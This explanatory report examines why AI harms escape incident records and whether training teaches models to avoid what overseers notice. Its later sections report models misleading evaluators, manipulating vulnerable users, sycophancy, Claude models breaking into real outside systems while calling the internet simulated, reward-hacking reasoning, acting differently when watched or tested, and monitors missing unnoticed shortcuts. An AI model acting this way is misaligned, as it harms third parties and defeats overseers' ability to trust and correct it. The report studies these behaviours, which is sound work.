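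Near misses can also be harder to notice in AI than in aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers may notice at once when two aircraft pass too close to each other, but a chatbot that almost persuades someone to make a dangerous decision may leave only an ordinary-looking conversation. Near-miss reporting therefore seems most promising for AI events that someone at the company is likely to see, such as the theft of model weights or a model getting around its controls.

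The proposal from Gomez and colleagues concentrates on events of this kind. They wrote eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, and one of them requires immediate escalation whether or not anyone has confirmed harm. It covers three situations:

- a model helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- model weights leave the developer's control;
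- the developer loses control of a model.

They borrowed the idea from the World Health Organization, which requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox. They argue that escalating before harm occurs is justified when there is little time to intervene, inaction would probably lead to severe and irreversible harm, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. Stolen weights could meet all three conditions, but the savings assistant would not, because its users could recover their money.

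Another criterion groups incidents that share a cause. The Grok chatbot, for example, generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at its peak. Millions of these images together would rank as severe, even though a single one might rank as moderate. A separate criterion covers near misses that reveal a fault affecting other systems or countries.

Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten cases. They escalated five, issued a lower-level alert for two and discarded three. They discarded an alleged plot involving the poison ricin even though they label it a near miss, so a criterion for near misses does not guarantee that every one leads to action. The exercise helped find gaps, but ten chosen cases can't show how many false alarms the criteria would cause or how many dangers they would miss in routine use.

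The exercise also exposed a type of harm that does not fit any rule built around separate events. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people at the time, showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The figure does not show that ChatGPT caused these problems. But if a chatbot makes some users' problems worse, the harm may continue for months without a clear beginning. A rule that required a separate event might then never apply. If the rule instead applied whenever such harm existed, it would apply permanently.

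Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from banks, which set a normal level of fraud losses and act when losses rise well above it. For AI, the trigger would be an abnormal change in how often a harm occurs, how severe it is or whom it affects. This could catch the savings assistant if it began steering users after an update, because its recommendations would shift towards the expensive funds. If it had steered them since launch, there would be no shift to detect, and the company would have to compare the assistant's recommendations with those of an unbiased adviser.

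## What do AI incident records miss?

Public AI incident databases mostly miss harm that is slow, private or spread thinly over many people. The laws that require companies to report incidents don't make the reports public, so the databases depend largely on journalists and volunteers. They will probably include a fatal crash or a shocking chatbot reply, but probably not harm that the affected person hasn't noticed.

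### Six filters between a harm and a database

The table shows how Mengesha and colleagues' six filters would apply to an invented case in which a chatbot persuades people to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets.

| Filter | What has to happen | How the harm can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone notices the harm | The user feels fine while their blood pressure rises |
| Attribution | Someone recognises AI as the cause | A doctor blames the patient's diet |
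| Recording | Someone makes a record, and it survives | The user has deleted the conversation |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The company keeps the complaint in an internal file |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a small local newspaper covers the story |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | Editors see a general trend and no particular incident |

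A harm must pass all six filters to be recorded, so their pass rates multiply. To illustrate with invented rates, if each filter lets through 80% of the harms that reach it, about 262 of every 1,000 harms end up in the database. If each lets through 30%, fewer than one does. Dramatic public harms may be closer to the first case and slow private ones to the second. If equal numbers of each occurred at those rates, the database would contain about 360 times as many public harms as private ones, and a reader might conclude that private harm hardly existed.

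Fixing a single filter would still leave most harms out of the database. If a new law made companies disclose everything they had on record, and the other five filters still each let through 30%, the share of harms in the database would rise from 0.7 to 2.4 per 1,000.

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) predicts gaps even where reporting is mandatory, because a system's logs may not cover what went wrong, for example, or someone may have destroyed them. Existing databases also usually lack sensitive material because reporting to them is voluntary, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) sends private data to a stranger, the most useful evidence may be the agent's written reasoning, which normally only the company and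 perhaps the user can see.

The recording of AI incidents depends on a small number of people. When Mengesha and colleagues examined the AI Incident Database, 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors had come across an article about an incident and passed it on.

Editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues could not establish exactly when the harm began or ended, and the case could count as one incident or as one per family. Some harms may not be visible in any individual. YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted an election result, which may have damaged public debate.

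### A count that rose from 2 to more than 10,000

Mengesha and colleagues tried to count conversations in which an American user sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage such thoughts or behavior. They had a language model search the AI Incident Database and estimate how many such conversations each entry represented. The total was 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025.

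Mengesha and colleagues attribute the jump to two of the 12 matching entries for 2025. One was based on an OpenAI statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking. The other was based on an assessment of chatbot characters, on several platforms, that seemed designed to promote suicide and other harms. Mengesha and colleagues don't separate the two entries' contributions, so OpenAI's share of the increase is unknown. The other ten entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and a warning from the American Psychological Association.

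The 2024 figure is therefore almost worthless as a measure of how often this happened. It consists of two suicides that had become public. Mengesha and colleagues also made a rough estimate from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use, and it was more than a million times higher:

| Source | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases only | 1 | 4 |
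| Estimate from company and usage data | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The estimate is shaky because it applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, and because the 2024 number relies on a rate that OpenAI published only in October 2025. Even if the estimate were a thousand times too high, the database would still have missed more than 99.9% of these conversations in 2024.

The trend in the database is also misleading. In one year, its count rose at least 5,000-fold, while the estimated number of conversations that went badly rose 1.7-fold. The number of conversations in which this harm could have occurred roughly tripled over the same year, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly probably fell, from about 60% to 33%.

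Counting company statements as incidents also penalises companies that disclose more. By May 2026, Google had not published a comparable figure for Gemini, the second most used chatbot. A reader comparing the companies' database entries could easily conclude that OpenAI had the bigger problem, when it had only published more.

### Slow harm to children

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and coded each by the main harm to the child. The most common was harm to dignity or identity, with 475 incidents. Of these, 316 involved sexualisation, such as fake nude images of classmates. Psychological harm came next, with 409 incidents, including 79 of addiction or compulsive use. The codebook also had a category for desensitisation, but it contained no incidents.

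Jiao and colleagues warn against using these numbers to rank the harms by how common they are. Dependency, subtle persuasion and long-term emotional problems build up in private and rarely produce an event that a journalist could report.

In one case Jiao and colleagues studied, a fourteen-year-old boy developed a close relationship with a character on the chatbot platform Character.AI over several months, and then died by suicide. They coded the harm as loss of life because they go by the reported outcome. His growing attachment appears only in the code for what went wrong with the system. If he had become just as dependent and survived, the case might never have reached a database.

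Safety checks have a similar blind spot, because developers usually assess a chatbot's replies one at a time. A child who exchanges 50 messages a day with an AI companion for six weeks could become dependent on it even if none of those 2,100 messages broke a rule.

The collection contains only incidents that became public, so the amount of slow harm it misses is unknown. The coding of harm categories is also uncertain. Agreement between coders was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, and researchers usually want at least 0.80 before drawing firm conclusions. The main argument doesn't depend on exact categories, though, because a database built largely from news reports will contain few harms that never make the news.

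### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose in their filings any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) checked whether these filings mention the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems had been involved in. They matched 1,901 incidents to the companies' filings from before and after each incident.

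Two incidents from November 2024 involved Alphabet, Google's parent company. In one, the Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk Alphabet's filings already warned of. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident.

| Kind of harm | Incidents | Type of risk missing from filings |
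|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 796 | 33% |
| Social system harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 169 | 98% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or fewer than 2%.

The gap is probably financial, since a crash can lead to a lawsuit or a recall, which investors care about. Damage to a country's press affects the whole population, and usually nobody in particular can sue over it. Chance doesn't explain the gap well. When Allmendinger and colleagues randomly shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents from the same year, the earlier filings covered 29% of social system harms on average, compared with 1% in the real data.

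The omitted risks may really have been unimportant to investors, so leaving them out wasn't necessarily concealment. Allmendinger and colleagues couldn't check this because they couldn't see what each incident cost. Some disclosure has improved. Before 2024, filings omitted the relevant risk for 85% of incidents in which AI demeaned social groups, for example through discriminatory or toxic content. Since then, they have omitted it for 3%.

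All 1,901 incidents had already passed the six filters, because they came from public databases. Allmendinger and colleagues therefore measured only whether companies disclosed types of harm that the public could already read about. They also counted generously, accepting one general sentence about a type of risk as a match. Disclosure is presumably worse for harms that nobody outside the company has found.

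### Why companies avoid writing harm down

Companies could record AI incidents better than anyone else because they have the logs and the engineers. McGregor (2026) explains why they seldom share such records in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database and expected companies to contribute to a common pool, but eight years after the work began, they had not done so as McGregor had hoped.

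On this account, liability is the obstacle. Anyone who sues for damages has to prove harm, and the company may have to hand over internal documents during the case. A frank report on what went wrong could become the best evidence against the company that wrote it. This legal risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 other lawsuits pending.

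Many companies instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports, which aren't labeled as harms. Engineers can use these to fix a product, but an outsider with access to them would still struggle to count harms.

McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. This could prevent future accidents, but it would do little for people already hurt, because the arrangement is meant to leave them with less to use in court. McGregor also suggests that governments start with security incidents, because collecting those is politically easier than collecting data that exposes powerful companies to lawsuits.

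McGregor offers this explanation as an experienced insider, but does not measure how many records companies avoid making. Allmendinger and colleagues found a low rate of self-reporting, which is consistent with the explanation, but companies may also not report incidents because nobody requires them to.

Liability probably makes companies write less down while making victims' accounts more public. For example, when Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for chatbot incidents involving self-harm, the matches included reports of lawsuits over cases of physical self-harm. But people sue only when they know that something has harmed them.

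### Harm that users rate highly

Some users seem pleased with conversations that left them worse off. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot distorts a user's beliefs, replaces the user's value judgments with its own, or leads the user to act against their own values.

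To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models read each conversation and rate its potential for disempowerment. The potential for severe distortion of beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. An example is Claude confirming a user's belief that relatives and intelligence agencies were conspiring against them. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations. Moderate or severe potential for any type of disempowerment was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

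Signs that the damage had happened were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, they appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had written and regretting it.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted a false belief. Conversations in which users had apparently acted against their values received a smaller share than average.

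The difference may arise because someone who regrets sending a message knows that something went wrong, while someone who now believes in a conspiracy may feel that Claude helped them see it. In one group of about 50 such cases, people had ended relationships or lost money, and most still held the belief. A company that looked for harm among its thumbs-down conversations would find the regretted messages but miss many of the false beliefs.

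Part of the contrast comes from the method, because Sharma and colleagues often relied on users' expressions of regret to identify actions that went against their values, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. That doesn't explain the high ratings for false beliefs. A more serious limitation is that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't.

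The automated ratings are only approximate. In a check against human judgments, more than 95% of the main model's ratings were within one level of the human's, but the scale has only four levels. A conversation that the model rated severe and a person rated moderate would still count as a success.

Sharma and colleagues consider their rates of actual harm probably a lower bound. A user may regret a decision months later and never return to tell the chatbot. In the December sample, they found no case in which Claude's value judgments had clearly displaced a user's own, but they warn that this doesn't prove none occurred. A person might recognise such a change only years later, so a single conversation is unlikely to show it.

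The share of rated conversations with potential for disempowerment grew during 2025, especially from about June, but the rise is hard to interpret. Claude may have been doing more harm, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with it. Claude may also have been making fewer plain mistakes, so that complaints about them made up a smaller share of the feedback.

### Undisclosed persuasion on Reddit

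In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award the persuasive comment a "delta". The researchers did not tell the forum's members that they were using AI.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, covers four months and 1,061 posts. The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI comment. For some posts, the AI received only the text. For others, it also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their earlier activity on Reddit. The remaining posts went to a model trained on comments that had previously earned deltas.

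| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| AI with personal details | 18% |
| AI with the post only | 17% |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9% |
| Ordinary users | 3% |

The comparison with ordinary users is weaker than it looks. The researchers included only the 478 posts that were still on the forum. A model also chose the best of 16 drafts for every comment, which is more effort than most Reddit users make. The Decoder reported 137 deltas for 1,783 AI comments, or about 8%, though the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

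The more important finding for incident records is that users "never raised concerns" that the comments might be AI-written. This comes from the researchers themselves, and some users may have had doubts they didn't voice. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, as writing that neither the moderators nor the company knew about the work beforehand. The researchers had planned to disclose the experiment once it was over. Without that plan, the posters might never have learned that AI-written comments had changed their minds.

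The experiment's bots posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Critics objected that the participants had not consented. The researchers defended running a field experiment by saying that earlier studies had often used paid volunteers who knew they were being observed. They also said that a researcher had reviewed every comment to keep out harmful content.

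The university's ethics committee had told the researchers that the project would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval and gave the principal investigator a warning. The researchers later decided not to publish their results. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the university promised stricter reviews, including coordinating with online communities before a study begins.

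Of the six filters, the problem here was attribution. Each delta publicly recorded that a poster had changed their mind, but the posters believed that a person had persuaded them. The harm was the deception, since changing someone's mind isn't harmful in itself and the argument may have been a good one. A poster could recognise the deception only by knowing that the survivor or counsellor did not exist.

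### Diffuse harm and concealed harm

Most of the harm in these studies would be missing from the records even if every company and AI system were entirely open. A child's growing dependency produces no obvious event to report, and a user with a false belief sees nothing to complain about. Filings omit damage to public debate because the rules cover risks to investors.

The Zurich researchers deliberately kept people from knowing that AI was involved. If McGregor is right that companies avoid written records for fear of lawsuits, they are also avoiding detection, like a government that benefits from not investigating torture. In both the Zurich study and the companies, people made the choice. None of these studies tested whether an AI system became better at escaping notice after oversight grew stricter, which a claim of displacement would need to show.

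Criminals also have a reason to hide. Mengesha and colleagues tried to find out whether attackers using AI were causing more data breaches at large financial firms, but no source recorded whether attackers had used AI. In one large collection of cases, breaches at these firms fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall mostly reflects noise and changes in who supplied the data. They concluded that they could not tell from the evidence whether the problem was getting better or worse.

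Whether harm is diffuse or concealed affects how one should look for it. Sharma and colleagues could find harm that users had not recognised by examining a very large number of conversations, because the signs were in the text. A random sample of comments from r/ChangeMyView would have been much less useful, because a reader would have had little reason to suspect the AI-written comments in it.

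## Does training teach AI systems to avoid what overseers notice?

Researchers showed in 2024 experiments that training can teach an AI model to avoid what its overseers notice. The evidence since then from companies' own models is more mixed. OpenAI's checks missed a flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, partly because users liked it. But when Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems in 2026, they acted recklessly and did not try to hide it.

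### How training rewards what goes unseen

Companies shape their models partly through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives a model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings can reflect whether a response is correct, safe, and liked by users. If a response is harmful in a way that none of these ratings capture, training reinforces it as much as it would a good response.

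Suppose a model that writes software can do each job in one of three ways. A monitor applies a penalty of 1 whenever it catches a shortcut.

| Behaviour | Reward | Chance of being caught | Average score after penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 1.0 | None | 1.0 |
| Obvious shortcut | 1.5 | 80% | 0.7 |
| Unnoticed shortcut | 1.4 | 5% | 1.35 |

The monitor makes the obvious shortcut a bad choice, but the shortcut it doesn't notice still scores better than honest work. Catching the obvious shortcut every time wouldn't change this. Honest work would score best only if the monitor caught the other shortcut more than 40% of the time.

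In a crude model of training, each round multiplies each behaviour's share of the jobs by its average score, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. If the AI starts out doing 90% of its jobs honestly, the shares change as follows.

| Per 1,000 jobs | At the start | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 900 | about 500 |
| Obvious shortcut | 90 | fewer than 1 |
| Unnoticed shortcut | 10 | about 500 |
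| Shortcuts caught | 72.5 | about 25 |

The monitor records about two-thirds fewer shortcuts than before, while the real number has risen fivefold. This displacement happened without anyone intending it. Even if the model took the rarely noticed shortcut on every job, the monitor would catch only 50 per 1,000 jobs, still fewer than at the start.

A larger penalty could solve the problem in principle. Honest work scores higher on average when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the extra 0.4 the shortcut earns. At a 5% chance, the penalty has to exceed 8. If the monitor also wrongly flags 2% of honest work, the penalty has to exceed about 13, and if it flags honest work as often as it flags the shortcut, no penalty is large enough. Penalising what a monitor detects can also teach a model to hide it, as Anthropic found when it penalised models for their answers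 about their own motives.

Training doesn't have to favour the unnoticed shortcut. It can't strengthen a behaviour the model never tries, and a company can change the task so that the shortcut earns less reward than honest work. If the reward for the unnoticed shortcut were 0.9 instead of 1.4, for example, honest work would earn more even if the monitor never caught the shortcut.

### Two experiments from 2024

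*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) examined reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give responses that people approve of. The models answered questions and wrote computer programs, and human evaluators judged the results. The usual reward imperfectly measured whether an answer was right, and models trained on it learned to persuade the evaluators even when the answer was wrong.

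The experimenters also trained models with a perfect reward to check whether the original reward was the cause. A model earned this reward only if its answer was correct or its program passed every test in the benchmark. These models gave more correct answers, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the models had learned to find the right answer but not to explain it well, so evaluators often chose "unsure".

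A company that judged these models only by approval would have concluded that rewarding correct answers achieved little or made the models worse. It might then have gone back to the reward that trained models to mislead people. Rewarding correct answers also requires an answer key, which nobody has for most of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether to leave a job.

In the other experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on thumbs-up-style feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

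This makes the harm hard to find. Among 10,000 users, 200 would be vulnerable and the rest would see nothing wrong. An auditor who read conversations with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of missing the vulnerable group entirely.

Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how many real people are vulnerable in this way or how easily a model could pick them out. But real users sometimes reward conversations that harm them. Sharma and colleagues found that people who had apparently adopted a false belief from Claude gave it a thumbs-up more often than average.

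Both experiments used models from 2024, which are far less capable than today's. The results are good evidence that training on approval can produce hidden harm, but we can't infer from them how often this happens in current products.

### An update that users liked

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, but also fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

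The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not say how much each change contributed.

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
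| Automated tests of the model's behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| Launch test for sycophancy | OpenAI did not have one |

The trial with users could not easily have caught the problem. Among other things, it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had trained the model to improve, so a good result on that measure mostly confirmed that the training had worked. The experts' doubts came from their own impressions of the model, but OpenAI decided that subjective impressions were not enough to hold back an update with good metrics. It later called this "the wrong call" and promised to let such impressions block future launches, even when the metrics look good.

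The flattery was plainly visible. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend, concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should, and began withdrawing the update on Monday. Training had strengthened a behaviour that the checks did not penalise, but the model had not learned to behave differently when someone was checking.

### Break-ins without concealment

The strongest evidence against the idea that current models have learned to hide comes from four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026. All four happened during cybersecurity tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a configuration mistake.

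| Model | What it did | How it treated the outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Kept describing the internet as simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Recognised the company as real but assumed that it was part of the exercise |
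| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system | Decided that the internet was a replica, then recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system and read one person's personal information | Treated the system as part of the exercise, but tried eight times to end the task |

Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight, and no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Mythos 5, for example, wrote early in its run that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was fake. A model that had learned to hide the evidence would be unlikely to write this down.

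The models' reactions to clearer information also suggest recklessness more than concealment. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with small changes. When Anthropic added a line stating plainly that the target was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder about which systems were off limits came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

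However, one result suggests that Mythos 5 changes what it admits depending on who will read its answer. Anthropic paused the run at various points and asked the model whether its actions might be causing real harm. The model acknowledged this possibility 13% of the time in general, and 27% of the time when Anthropic described its answer as a private note that the operators would not read. Anthropic considers the effect small, but it is closer to how a person under scrutiny behaves than anything else in the four incidents.

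Nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran, so the models had little reason to hide anything. The incidents are good evidence that these models don't habitually conceal harm, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they expected a penalty for being caught. Anthropic was also assessing its own models, although it has agreed to give METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. The four cases exclude one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet in that case too, during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

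### How the break-ins came to light

The models left full transcripts of what they did, but Anthropic did not discover the break-ins until after another company disclosed a similar problem. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that it began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything.

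The three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding one of the six. Anthropic found them because it knew to search for signs that a model had reached the internet.

Even then, the search missed the Opus 4.6 incident from January. Anthropic found it in August, when it was gathering transcripts for METR and noticed a set of runs that the search had skipped. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

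The trace of the January break-in sat undetected in the company's own files for about seven months. No model had to hide anything for this to happen.

Anthropic's automated monitoring would not necessarily have helped. When Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the transcripts, the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the internet as simulated. Without seeing that reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. But ignoring what the model wrote would have backfired with the internal research model. The monitor caught that incident only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it, and flagged nothing when given only the record of actions. Other monitors that Anthropic had recently built to block such behaviour as it happens caught it reliably.

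Anthropic had made a similar mistake. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment and said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

### Whether training rewarded the behaviour

Anthropic also searched its training records for the cause, using an automated classifier to look for episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, justified breaking it and then broke it. The largest category for Mythos 5, at 42.1% of flagged episodes, was reasoning that Anthropic summarised as "The tests won't check this". In one example, the model concluded that restarting a program technically broke the instructions, but that the grading checked only the final state of a file.

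This closely resembles the unnoticed shortcut. Since the classifier flagged 1.7% to 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes, reasoning of this kind probably appeared in about 1% of them.

The share of episodes flagged for biased reasoning fell from 3.4% at an early stage of Mythos 5's training to 2.0% at a late one. It also fell for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, and stayed roughly flat for three others. If training had been rewarding biased reasoning, the share should have risen over time, as use of the unnoticed shortcut did in the example. Anthropic concluded that its training tasks do not directly encourage such reasoning.

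This is better evidence about real training than either of the 2024 experiments, but the classifier depends on what the model writes down, which does not always include everything that affects its actions. If a model learned to take the same shortcut without mentioning it, the flagged share would fall while the behaviour stayed the same. The figures also combine every kind of biased reasoning, so the category about unchecked rules could have grown while others shrank.

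Other results suggest that rewarding shortcuts in training can make a model more willing to break into someone else's system. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in a task to score well without doing it properly. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs. None of the eight released models that Anthropic tested did so.

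People at Anthropic also did some of the selecting, by choosing between two trained versions of Mythos 5. The first practised on tasks designed to teach it limits, such as an impossible task in which it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The second did not practise on these tasks, and it also lost reward for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually bad behaviour.

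Anthropic made this choice based on clear evidence of how pleasant the model was to use, while its evidence of how safe the model was was weak. It was not trying to conceal anything. OpenAI had done much the same with the sycophantic update.

Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. These rates are only a rough guide, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the models. The two newer models also scored better on a separate test of biased reasoning. Anthropic had not been measuring biased reasoning across its training runs before the incidents, so it had not been choosing models by their scores on it, which makes a real improvement more likely than displacement.

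In the simulated exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their surroundings were fake, which they were. This is an important weakness of the exercise because we can't infer from it how the models would behave on real systems that they believed to be real.

### When a model knows that it is being tested

A test is less informative if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) measured this with a task that tempted models to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour.

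| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as much when the test was announced as when it was not. This may have an innocent explanation, since a model could reasonably read the announcement as a request to be careful. The post describes a couple of days' work and calls the results very tentative.

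It also reports that Fable 5.2 seemed so honest on a wider set of tasks that peralice at first suspected the automatic graders of accusing it wrongly. A closer look showed that the model had falsely described the numbers in its own code. As with Mythos 5, the overseer had been inclined to believe the model's account.

None of this establishes that training caused the difference between the two models. However, OpenAI has seen a related behaviour develop during training. By the end of a phase aimed at improving capabilities, its models sometimes reasoned so elaborately about tests and grading that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. Such reasoning can also make a model look worse, because it may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly conclude that it will earn a reward for following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

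A model could go further and consider how training will change it. Højmark and Newman (2026) describe this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. While reading transcripts from routine tests of the language model GLM-5.3, they noticed that it occasionally considered how its actions might shape later models. For example, it sometimes reasoned that if it misbehaved now, training could make misbehaviour more likely in future. Nobody had prompted it to think about this, and the tasks did not mention training.

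A model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them. Suppose a model would take a harmful shortcut on 30% of jobs in ordinary use, but never when it believes it is in training. Training would therefore never penalise the shortcut, and the model could still take it on 30% of jobs after release. This model would influence which behaviour training favours, whereas in the earlier example training favoured the unnoticed shortcut without the model understanding anything about the monitor.

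Højmark and Newman did not find that GLM-5.3 does this. It seemed to be protecting goals it apparently thought its developers wanted, and its reasoning about reinforcing misbehaviour could even lead it to behave better. The transcripts came from tests, not training, so they don't show whether the model reasoned this way during training or whether such reasoning changed the result.

The cause is also uncertain. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the reasoning grew out of earlier habits of thinking about graders and rewards, which GLM-5.3 developed during reinforcement learning. To find out, researchers would have to search the training records, which outsiders usually cannot see. Højmark and Newman urge any developer that finds such reasoning there to make it public.

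## Can harm be measured when no single case shows it?

An AI system may leave no evidence of harm in any one conversation, but the harm can often be measured across thousands of them. Researchers can look for it by reading random samples, running randomised trials, surveying users or estimating trends. This is difficult, and Sidhu and colleagues describe counting harm that spreads across many people as an open problem. They also warn that the company running a system may be unable to detect such harm.

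### Reading a random sample

Reviewers who read cases at random don't have to wait for a complaint. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest draws a daily random sample of the content users saw and has a language model label the items that break a rule. The resulting estimates correlate only weakly with confirmed user reports, so reports alone would have been a poor guide to how common violations were.

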